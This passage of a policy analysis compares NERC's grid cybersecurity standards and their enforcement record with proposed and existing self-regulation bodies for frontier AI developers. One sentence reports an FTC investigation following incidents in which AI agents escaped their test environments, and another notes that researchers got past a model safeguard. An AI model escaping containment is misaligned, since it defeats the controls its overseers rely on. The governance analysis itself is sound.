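| CIP-003 | Management and low-impact systems | Version 11 approved in March 2026 |
| CIP-004 | Staff and training | Version 8 approved in March 2026 |
| CIP-005 | Network boundaries | Version 8 approved in March 2026 |
| CIP-006 | Physical protection of computer systems | Version 7.1 approved in March 2026 |
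| CIP-007 | System security, including patches | Version 7.1 approved in March 2026 |
| CIP-008 | Incident reporting and response | Version 7.1 approved in March 2026, new reporting threshold in drafting |
| CIP-009 | Recovery plans | Version 7.1 approved in March 2026 |
| CIP-010 | Changes to systems and checks for weaknesses | Version 5 approved in March 2026 |
| CIP-011 | Protection of information | Version 4.1 approved in March 2026 |
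| CIP-012 | Communication between control centres | None in the March 2026 orders |
| CIP-013 | Supply chain | Version 3 approved in March 2026, further changes in drafting |
| CIP-014 | Physical security of critical substations | Revision adopted by NERC's board in June 2026 |
| CIP-015 | Internal network monitoring | Revision adopted by NERC's board in June 2026 |

Most of the changes approved in March 2026 are about virtualisation, which lets one physical machine do the work of several separate computers. When FERC (2025) proposed to approve the changes, it explained that the older standards assumed each device had its own hardware and software. This made rules about what was inside or outside a protected network hard to apply to software that could move between machines. The revised standards allow companies to use virtual machines but do not require it.

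FERC objected to one part of NERC's text, a proposal to replace the technical exceptions from Order 706 with a simpler rule. Under that rule, a company could decide without permission that its equipment was incapable of meeting a requirement, but it would have to choose an equally effective safeguard and keep evidence for its next audit. NERC argued that applications for exceptions had fallen sharply and that the old procedure was a burden. FERC worried that neither it nor NERC would know how often companies were excusing themselves from requirements.

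FERC approved all 11 virtualisation standards, with conditions, in Order 919 on 19 March 2026. Companies do not need permission for an exception, but NERC must set clear criteria and require companies to report each exception they use. NERC must also send FERC a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. FERC had also approved many of the first reliability standards with conditions in 2007.

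The order took effect on 26 May 2026, but companies have about two more years to comply. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 April 2028, but NERC's plan sets it at the first day of the first calendar quarter starting at least 24 months after the order took effect, which would be 1 July 2028. Companies that want to use virtual machines sooner can adopt the new standards early, after notifying their regional body. The first of three early-adoption dates was in late November 2026, six months after the order took effect.

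Other changes are at an earlier stage. FERC's Order 912 requires NERC to close gaps in the supply-chain rules. The order took effect on 24 November 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025). In August 2026, NERC expected to finish drafting these changes by December, along with new rules for companies that use outside cloud services. It estimated that the cloud project would take 7,080 hours of experts' time, about a third of the total for the nine projects it hoped to complete before the new drafting process begins.

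## Where did the NERC system fail?

In April 2009, NERC's chief security officer warned the electricity industry that it might be leaving important equipment unprotected. Companies decided for themselves which assets, such as substations and control centres, were critical, and the standards required a company that declared none to protect almost nothing.

Assante (2009), in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, reported on a survey covering the second half of 2008. Only 31 per cent of the separate companies that answered had declared a critical asset, and 23 per cent had declared any critical computer equipment. Assante had expected low totals because most small companies own nothing vital to the grid. But only 29 per cent of companies that owned or ran power stations had declared a critical asset, and fewer than 63 per cent of transmission owners had.

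Because the grid has to survive the loss of any one line or generator, few assets look critical on their own. Assante argued that cyberattacks are different because an intruder can reach many sites at once and can misuse equipment as well as disable it. For example, someone with access to ten substations might open all their circuit breakers in the same minute. Assante suspected that companies had built their lists of critical assets from nothing, and suggested that they start with every asset and rule out those that weren't critical.

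The survey counted a small company the same as one with dozens of power stations, so, as FERC (2009) pointed out, nobody could tell how much of the country's generating capacity the 29 per cent owned. Few important plants were missing if those companies owned nine-tenths of it, but most might have been if they owned only a third. FERC still considered the gap serious.

On 19 April 2012, FERC approved 17 uniform criteria to replace the companies' own methods, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Bright Line Criteria for Identifying Critical Assets* (2012). The criteria were part of Version 4 of the standards, but Version 5 replaced it before anyone had to comply. Companies therefore kept their own methods until July 2016, more than seven years after Assante's letter. Version 5 also gave every covered system at least some protection. This expanded the standards' coverage from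 a fairly small number of devices to "literally millions", according to NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022). The companies' own selections had left out a great many devices, though most of them matter little individually.

### Local lines and small systems

Fixed criteria could not close every gap, because section 215 excludes local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that carry power to homes and businesses. Macey and colleagues note that most outages happen on these lines. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by breaking into three distribution companies. In the United States, the states are mainly responsible for overseeing the security of such companies.

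An attack on many customers' appliances at once may have effects beyond the local distribution lines that the standards exclude. The usual defence of the exclusion is that a fault on a local line stays local. If hackers could switch on 500,000 internet-connected electric heaters of 3 kilowatts each, demand would jump by 1,500 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that federal plans for grid security had not assessed the danger from such appliances. NERC and FERC could not extend the standards to distribution lines without a change in the law.

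They did have authority over low-impact systems, whose owners have the lightest duties under the CIP standards. These owners must limit access, plan for incidents, make staff aware of security, and guard against malicious software on laptops and memory sticks brought on site. In March 2019, an attacker exploited a known flaw in the firewalls of a low-impact control centre and several generating sites, repeatedly interrupting communications between them. Each interruption lasted a few minutes, and nobody lost power.

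A bigger worry is a simultaneous attack on many low-impact systems. Suppose five power stations of 400 megawatts each use the same software for remote access. None reaches the 1,500-megawatt threshold for medium impact, but an attacker who found a flaw in the software could shut down all five, a loss of 2,000 megawatts. NERC had based the threshold on the loss of one large asset in a single event, and assumed that a neighbouring region could make up part of the shortfall. FERC officials told GAO that they had considered coordinated attacks when they approved the threshold, but lacked the information to build a credible scenario.

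NERC replied that the threshold encourages owners to divide their control systems into smaller ones. One break-in could stop 1,600 megawatts if two 800-megawatt generators share a control network, but only 800 if each has its own. NERC reports that many owners separated their networks after Version 5 required them to classify their systems. But dividing the network also moves both halves into the low-impact tier, where the rules are lighter. GAO added that if both halves have the same weakness, a second break-in may take little extra effort.

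After the SolarWinds attack, a team of security and compliance experts from the industry reviewed the low-impact tier at the request of NERC's board. The team defended the tiers, arguing that the grid already survives the loss of single substations to lightning and single generators to worn bearings, so losing one to a hacker should be no worse. It added that applying strict rules to all of the grid's millions of devices would take staff away from the control centres, where one intruder could do the most damage.

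The team accepted that a coordinated attack was different, and ranked unauthorised remote access and malicious software as the most likely and most damaging methods. They proposed the three protections that later became CIP-003-11. This compromise was reasonable but slow. GAO had recommended in August 2019 that FERC evaluate the danger. FERC opened an inquiry in June 2020 and withdrew it in 2025, partly because NERC had by then submitted the new standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). FERC approved the standard in March 2026.

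### How the standards compared with NIST's framework

GAO also compared the CIP standards with the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide for all critical industries. The framework divides good practice into five functions, 23 categories and 108 subcategories. GAO rated a category as fully covered if the CIP standards addressed all its subcategories, substantially covered if they addressed at least two-thirds, and partly covered if they addressed at least one-third.

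| Function | Categories | Fully covered | Substantially covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Protect systems | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Detect incidents | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Respond | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Recover | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 3 |

The standards fully covered areas such as access control and response planning, but they did not require a company to decide how much risk it would tolerate, or to plan and test its incident response with its suppliers.

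NERC disagreed with the ratings and said its own experts had found substantially more overlap. It also argued that auditors must be able to check a mandatory standard at every utility in the country, whereas NIST's framework is voluntary. FERC officials added that they had no authority over suppliers. GAO answered that the framework only calls for a company to manage its own dealings with suppliers.

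NERC has a good point about auditing, because it would be hard to fine a company for having the wrong tolerance for risk. Counting categories also gives a statement of business priorities the same weight as control over who can log in, so weakness in 15 of the 23 categories does not mean that the grid had only a third of the security it needed. The weakness in detection was more concrete, since an intruder who got past a company's outer defences might go unnoticed.

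Mabee (2020), a campaigner for stricter grid security, raised the gap in a formal complaint to FERC in May 2020. FERC had already agreed to consider GAO's findings, and it included the gap in the inquiry it opened that June. The inquiry led to the 2023 order for monitoring inside networks, which in turn led to CIP-015. FERC (2023) also gave NERC 12 months to produce a study of the systems that the order left out. GAO has since marked its recommendation as implemented, although no company has to comply with CIP-015 yet.

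### Twelve years to a winter standard

NERC was slower still to require power stations to prepare for cold weather. In February 2011, a freeze in Texas and the Southwest disabled many power stations and led to rolling blackouts. Investigators from FERC and NERC found that owners had not protected their plants properly, although a freeze in 1989 had caused similar failures. They recommended preparing for winter earlier and improving the insulation and heating of vulnerable equipment. NERC then issued voluntary guidance.

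Plants in the South failed again during a cold snap in 2014. NERC explained in detail how the equipment had failed, but Texas grid operators ignored its recommendations, according to a news report that Macey and colleagues cite. Another freeze followed in January 2018, and the next year FERC and NERC staff called for a mandatory standard. NERC had not finished writing it when Winter Storm Uri reached Texas in February 2021.

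The Texas grid operator had to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand to save the rest of the system, and millions of people lost power, some for days. Macey and colleagues cite a state estimate of at least 210 deaths and $80 billion to $130 billion in losses. Frozen equipment was the largest cause of failures at power stations. About four-fifths of these freezing failures happened at temperatures above the minimum the owner said the plant was designed for.

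FERC approved the first mandatory requirements, which included winter preparation plans and staff training, in August 2021. They took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the 2011 freeze. Before they took effect, Winter Storm Elliott forced utilities in the Southeast to cut off customers in December 2022. A stricter standard on protecting plants from freezing took effect in October 2024, and NERC's board approved a revision of it in 2025 without a successful ballot.

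FERC and NERC share responsibility for the earlier delay with the voters who resisted that revision. FERC cannot write standards, but it could have ordered NERC to submit one at any time after 2011. For years, both bodies relied on advice instead. NERC also has no authority over gas wells and pipelines, many of which froze in 2021 and left power stations short of fuel, so a winter standard would have prevented only part of the disaster. But at the plants that failed within their own design limits, inspectors could have found the problem and owners could have fixed it.

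The grid came through severe cold in January 2024 and January 2025 without ordered blackouts. This is encouraging, but Texas had also introduced its own winter rules, and neither storm hit the state as hard as Uri did.

### Two views of self-regulation

Macey and colleagues see the 2021 blackout as one sign of a deeper problem. In their view, self-regulation works when an industry has expertise that government lacks, its companies have good reason to police one another, and its interests match the public's. They think the electricity industry met these conditions reasonably well for decades, and they say NERC did an "admirable job" of limiting major blackouts in that period.

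Macey and colleagues argue that the industry is no longer well placed to write the grid's reliability standards. NERC's members know a great deal about traditional power stations, but less about running a grid on wind, solar power and batteries. When one monopoly supplied a region, everyone knew whom to blame for a blackout. Now the fault could lie with a generator, a line owner, a grid operator or a gas supplier. Established companies also have the most influence over the standards, which they believe favours fossil-fuel plants over newer ways of keeping the grid reliable. Macey and colleagues want more direct government control.

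First and Faugust, the two FERC lawyers, judge the system more favourably. They describe it as starting with rigid rules and procedures and gradually coming to focus on the largest risks. They say FERC let NERC try faster and more flexible methods but insisted on keeping enough oversight to correct mistakes. They write in a personal capacity, but they know the system from the inside and may be sympathetic to it.

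The two accounts differ partly because they use different measures of success. First and Faugust ask whether FERC and NERC have developed workable standards and enforced them. The record on tree trimming supports their view. Macey and colleagues ask whether the grid is ready for extreme weather and a new mix of power sources, and the winters of 2011 to 2021 suggest that it was not. Some of what Macey and colleagues want is outside NERC's control, since section 215 does not let NERC order anyone to build transmission lines or power stations.

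They also disagree about whether FERC's oversight is enough to overcome the industry's influence. The winter case gives some support to both sides. NERC's board overrode the voters once FERC set a deadline, but FERC took a decade to set one, and did so only after a deadly blackout.

The critique applies less directly to the CIP standards. Macey and colleagues acknowledge that NERC has paid attention to cybersecurity, and complain mainly that it has neglected newer sources of flexibility. Their doubts about incentives still apply, because the companies that vote on a security standard will have to pay for it. The 2008 survey is consistent with those doubts, though some companies may have misunderstood what "critical" meant.

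### Paperwork and light penalties

Binding standards can also lead companies to spend money on proving that they comply instead of on security. In their first audits, companies discovered that describing a good procedure was no use without documents showing they had followed it. In Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?*, James Stanton, a compliance consultant, recalled their anger at the extra work. The requirements were especially hard on small companies, where one employee often handled compliance alongside other duties.

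FERC estimated that each of the 1,673 companies covered by CIP-003-11 would need about 154 hours for documentation over three years, at a cost of $14,938. It put the one-time cost of carrying out the new protections at about $19,000 for a small company. Documentation would therefore account for 44 per cent of a small company's total cost, although some of it consists of writing the procedures that staff will follow.

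Auditors need records, but a company can keep excellent records of a weak safeguard. Several grid owners also told GAO they could not always tell what the standards required, and one said working it out took significant time and effort.

NERC's penalties were modest. By the end of 2016, its programme had produced about $47.8 million in penalties for breaches of all its reliability standards, not counting additional penalties in cases with FERC. That is roughly $4,000 a year for each of at least 1,200 companies over nine and a half years. Stanton put the average cost of managing compliance for a small company at $40,000 to $50,000, apparently per year. The average fine was too small to explain that spending, so companies probably feared a rare large fine or wanted to avoid the trouble of a failed audit.

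NERC has tried to reduce the paperwork by concentrating on the most serious risks. In the early years, even trivial violations required long case files, so First and Faugust head their account of that period "Rigorous to a Fault". From 2012, FERC allowed NERC to close many minor cases with a short record and no fine. In 2014, according to Power Magazine, NERC's regional bodies began to assess how much risk each company posed to the grid and to check the riskiest companies most thoroughly. The assessment changes which standards the regional body monitors, but the company must still follow all the standards that apply to it.

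This makes better use of auditors' time, but small companies with only low-impact systems get less attention, and an attacker planning to combine attacks on many small targets might look for them. Regional bodies could reduce the danger by inspecting a few small companies at random each year, so that none could count on avoiding inspection.

### Why violators stay anonymous

NERC used to publish its CIP penalty cases with the company's name removed. Reporters sometimes identified the company, as they did with the $10 million settlement of 2019. GAO's report that year still called the company only "an undisclosed entity".

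In August 2019, FERC and NERC staff proposed a more open policy of publishing the violator's name, the standards it had broken and the size of the penalty, while keeping the technical details secret. After receiving comments, they reversed course and announced in September 2020 that each filing would be entirely confidential.

The case for secrecy is that even a short notice can help an attacker. If a notice names a utility and cites the standard on system security, a hacker might guess that the utility has been slow to install patches. A collection of notices could show which utilities struggle with which safeguards, even if each notice reveals little. Repairs to grid equipment can take years, and a company that has fixed one weakness may have similar ones elsewhere. Utilities might also report fewer of their own violations if they expected bad publicity.

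These are good reasons to delay publication, but weaker reasons never to publish. FERC could release a company's name and the size of its penalty several years after a regional body confirmed the repairs. That would answer some of the critics who wanted a name published after the $10 million settlement, and let outsiders check whether NERC treats large and small companies alike.

### Did the standards reduce attacks?

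Stanton wrote in 2017 that no cyberattack had caused a power outage in North America, and GAO knew of no such outage in the United States as of 2019. There had been none before the CIP standards became enforceable either, so this record cannot show that the standards made a difference.

Such attacks would probably be rare even without the standards. If the chance of an attack that caused an outage were 5 per cent each year, there would still be a 60 per cent chance of ten years without one (0.95 to the tenth power). Outages are also a poor measure of successful attacks. The Volt Typhoon hackers tried to stay hidden in American networks, and an intruder who is waiting for a war does not cause outages before it starts.

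According to GAO, companies have had to report attempted as well as successful break-ins to protected networks since January 2021. A rise in reported incidents after that date could therefore reflect the new rule, better detection or more attacks. Some of the relevant evidence is also secret. Michael Assante told Congress in 2009 that much of the information about threats to the grid was classified, and that the government had limited opportunities to share it with the companies concerned (*Testimony of Michael J. Assante*).

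Estimates of what an attack could do are also unreliable. One federal assessment modeled only part of the grid, as it existed around 1980. In earlier work on smart grids, which use digital communications to manage electricity supply, GAO found that the industry lacked good ways to measure whether cybersecurity spending improved security.

There is better evidence that the standards changed what companies do. Owners divided their control networks after Version 5 took effect, and the company behind the $10 million settlement agreed to reorganise its compliance work. These changes should make attacks harder, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

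FERC could collect some of the missing evidence without naming anyone. Michael Ravnitzky, one of the two members of the public who criticised CIP-003-11, suggested that companies report anonymous figures on how well they detect and respond to intruders. In March 2026, FERC declined to order the study that would have included these figures, because NERC was already reviewing threats to low-impact systems.

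## What joint standards bodies do frontier AI developers have, and what binds them?

In December 2026, frontier developers had one established joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them were planning a second. Six companies had also signed a one-page accord with President Donald Trump on how they would control their models. None of these arrangements gave anyone the right to penalize a developer that protects its model weights poorly.

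### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. By July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site. The Forum publishes non-binding advice on testing models, managing their risks and securing them. Its security work includes a 2024 brief on foundational practices, which adapts ordinary cybersecurity to frontier models.

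In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities. If one developer discovers that hackers are posing as job applicants to get access to its weights, it can warn the others before the hackers apply to them too. This kind of sharing puts little burden on members and helps all of them, so it may work reasonably well without penalties.

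The agreement is the closest thing the Forum has to a binding rule, but it binds members only weakly. The Forum has announced no penalty for withholding information, and members would struggle to prove that another member had concealed a break-in they didn't know about. Expulsion would also do little harm. A shop that can no longer accept Visa cards loses customers, but xAI has built and sold frontier models without belonging to the Forum.

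### Hassabis's proposal for an AI version of FINRA

In June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put export controls on two of Anthropic's models within days of their launch, after researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard on one of them. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but had to disable both models worldwide. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or playbook. Developers now had a practical reason to want a predictable process that they designed themselves, as power companies did before 2005.

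Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a process in an essay on X in July. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American brokerage firms under government oversight. FINRA has power over brokers because the law generally requires them to join before selling securities to the public.

According to TechCentral, the AI developers would fund the new body and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from models that act on their own. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt.

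Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Only this later stage would make the standard binding, and it would need government action.

The voluntary stage could be expensive for participants. If a new model would earn its developer an extra $20 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost $600 million, and a rival that skipped the review could use the month to win customers. A developer could avoid most of the cost by submitting the model during its own testing, but then the reviewers might not see the final version. Hassabis expected developers to take part anyway because being tested would bring prestige. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, was doubtful, pointing out that international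 bodies such as the Basel banking committee had worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly supported the proposal. Hassabis wanted the rules to apply regardless of a model's country of origin, but he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

The proposed tests also examine what a model can do, not how well its developer protects it from theft. A model could pass because of safeguards that a thief with a copy of its weights could get around, so the review would protect the public properly only if someone also checked the developer's security.

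Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in a June essay that a federal agency hold the power instead. It would be similar to the Federal Aviation Administration and could legally block unsafe models. Such an agency could write its own rules, which FERC cannot do for the grid, and would depend less on the companies it regulated. But Congress would have to create it, and it would have to compete with the developers for scarce experts. A private body could start sooner and pay them more. The Trump administration had shown little enthusiasm for an agency. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

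### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Anthropic was helping to build a private body even though Amodei had argued for a public one. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reported that the companies tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

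According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, define what the developers' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice, set qualifications for independent auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before release. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought it should, because they doubted that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

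The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, as FINRA has. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the companies to reach a consensus within the industry before the government got involved.

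Without the federal role, SAFA would resemble FINRA mainly in its organisation. A broker that FINRA expels cannot easily keep trading, but a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. Its membership rules were also undecided. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. It is hard to see how SAFA could bind a company that had not agreed to its standards.

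Meta seems unlikely to agree soon. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some critics worried that SAFA would become a barrier to entry for smaller rivals. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes create new organisations simply to respond to public concern.

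None of these reports lists protecting model weights among SAFA's tasks. A SAFA guideline on security incidents might require members to report a theft of weights, and SAFA might also have to decide what counts as keeping the security promises in some developers' voluntary commitments. But an incident report comes after the theft, and clarifying each company's own promise would not give them all the same standard. For that, SAFA would need a separate rule, such as a minimum security level for models above some level of capability, and there is no sign that it plans one.

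By early December 2026, no reliable source had reported SAFA's launch. It was still a plan, with no published rules or confirmed chief executive.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's story, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, including Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed the draft order. The accord suits Zuckerberg's view better than SAFA does. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

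Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed

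The accord lists cybersecurity, along with biological and chemical threats, as an area in which companies should monitor their models, so the mention is mostly about what models might do to other people's computers. The quoted text contains no request that companies protect their model weights from theft.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. The accord sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. These meetings could eventually produce a shared written standard, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that they may raise antitrust concerns.

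The auditing promise is the most useful of the four, but the accord does not specify who counts as independent, what the auditor should test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A developer can pick any auditor and pay it directly. The PCI Security Standards Council at least approves card-industry assessors, though even that did not guarantee strict checks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the accord does leave her question open. SAFA's planned auditor qualifications could help to fill this gap if the signatories chose to use them.

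On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the companies and set the first dates. The White House listed SpaceX, rather than xAI, among those present. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board committee is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have it meet by that date to review compliance.

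Slightly oddly, an auditor may start work a month before the company must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. This could help if the auditor points out weaknesses while the company is still writing its standards. But the word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own, and a company that expects an audit has a reason to choose standards it already meets. A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no penalty, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

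Companies may still hesitate to break a promise to a president whose government used an export-control order to disable two of Anthropic's models in June. The R Street Institute, a think tank, called the order "a standing policy tool" against any company that became inconvenient. The threat is real, but it is not tied to the accord. A developer could lose access to its market even if it kept all four promises, and might face no penalty for breaking them. The threat therefore gives companies a reason to please the administration rather than to meet a security standard.

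Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, dismissed the accord, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Self-regulation worked better in the card and electricity industries, but there the card brands and NERC could fine companies.

Some developers made similar promises abroad in November 2026, when ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and six governments signed a declaration called the Paris call. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings of danger, and develop and follow common technical standards. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how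 anyone would enforce the declaration.

### Could the FTC punish a broken promise?

The accord may have some legal force through consumer law, since the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. Londono (2026) argued in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the FTC could punish companies that break their public promises. Zweifel-Keegan likewise wrote in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce the White House commitments.

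According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the test requires a representation, omission or practice by a company that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision.

Suppose a developer tells its customers that an independent auditor has checked how it protects its model weights, when no auditor has. A reasonable customer would have no way of knowing the claim was false. The FTC would have a good case if it could also show that the claim affected people's decisions to buy.

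The promises in the accord are much harder to break so clearly. A company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise to hire one. The 31 January date for board committees to meet is only an aim, so missing it would be deceptive only if the company never intended to try or later claimed the committee had met. Amodei made a more specific promise on X on 12 September, that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". An investigator could check that by asking the evaluators what they can open.

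Materiality is also harder to show for promises about weight security. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters loses little if a foreign government steals a copy of the model, so customers may not care much about the promise. The FTC has long presumed that explicit claims matter to buyers, but a company can contest that presumption.

The penalty would probably also come late. The FTC typically cannot use its general powers to fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company violates the order. A developer that broke a promise for the first time could therefore expect an expensive investigation and perhaps years of supervision, but not a charge that grows every 30 days, as Visa's does.

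The FTC's willingness to act is also uncertain. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has argued for giving the AI industry room to develop, and under him the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. In its 2025 AI plan, the government told the agency to avoid theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". But according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the FTC has continued to pursue companies that lie about AI products, while pulling back from cases about what the products can do. By the end of September 2026, it had also opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments.

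So the claim is partly right. The FTC can punish a developer for lying about its security, but not simply for having poor security after promising very little. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague or make none. A standards body could counter that by requiring members to publish precise statements of what they have done, such as which security level they meet and who checked it. The FTC could then prove much more easily that a statement was false.

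### How the bodies compare

The table scores each arrangement on the four elements of a compliance system as they stood in early December 2026. "Partial" means the element exists but has an important gap, and "planned" means it exists only as a proposal. The scores cover AI safety in general, and would be lower for weight security alone, which none of the arrangements clearly requires.

| Body or agreement | Authority | Requirements | Verification | Enforcement |
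|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Weak: members can leave at little cost | Partial: advice, plus an agreement to share information | None | None announced |
| Hassabis's proposed body | Planned: government backing, legal force later | Planned: tests for dangerous abilities | Planned: review up to 30 days before release | None at first, later exclusion from the US market |
| SAFA | Planned: no federal role, membership undecided | Planned: testing, incident reports, auditor qualifications | Planned: outside testers, possibly its own tests | Undefined |
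| White House Accord | Weak: the president's backing but no supervising agency | Partial: four layers of control with little detail | Partial: auditors that the companies choose, due by 31 December | None of its own, though the FTC could pursue false claims |
| Paris call | Weak: six governments, without the United States or China | Partial: a promise to develop common standards | Partial: some independent testing | Unclear |

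## Could frontier developers enforce a security standard by contract?

The card brands wrote rules for merchants, who could not reject the rules without losing customers. A consortium of frontier developers would write rules for its own members. A heavily fined member could resign and keep selling its models, unless someone outside the consortium cared whether it belonged.

Anthropic showed in September 2026 how easily a company can drop out of a voluntary arrangement. For about two years, most major developers had let the AI Security Institute, a British government body, test their models before or shortly after release. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, a first for a major model. Critics complained, but no contract or law required Anthropic to take part.

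Developers may still be willing to sign contracts with each other. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models. Each would give the other access through the interface that paying customers use, and promise not to keep the other's data. Either company could partly enforce such an agreement by cutting off an uncooperative partner's access. But a tester with a customer's access can't see where the weights are stored or who can copy them.

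To have anything like the card brands' power, the consortium would need help from someone who can withhold what developers need.

### Who could play the card brand's part?

Cloud providers have strong leverage over developers that rent their computers. If Microsoft or Amazon refused to serve a developer that had failed an audit, the developer would struggle to switch providers quickly, because few companies have enough spare chips to run a frontier model for millions of users. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer whose activity endangers the service or other people, so a clause on protecting model weights would extend a power that providers commonly have. Frontier developers negotiate their own agreements, which are largely confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether some already contain such a clause.

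However, cloud providers own parts of the companies they would have to punish. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A provider that suspended one of these developers would lose a major customer and damage its own investment. Google also trains frontier models in its own data centres, so no outside provider could cut it off. And because the weights are stored on rented computers, the cloud provider is responsible for some of their security. After a theft, it might have to decide whether its customer or its own staff had been careless.

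A chip supplier has the most leverage over a developer before it delivers the chips. Nvidia could refuse to sell to a developer with poor security, but a developer that already has its chips can use them for years. The threat of withholding the next order would still matter to a fast-growing developer, though Google and Amazon offer chips they designed themselves. Nvidia has also invested in several of its customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said laboratories that cannot contain their experiments should shut down rather than ship unsafe products, but he opposes new AI regulation, according to Fladgate.

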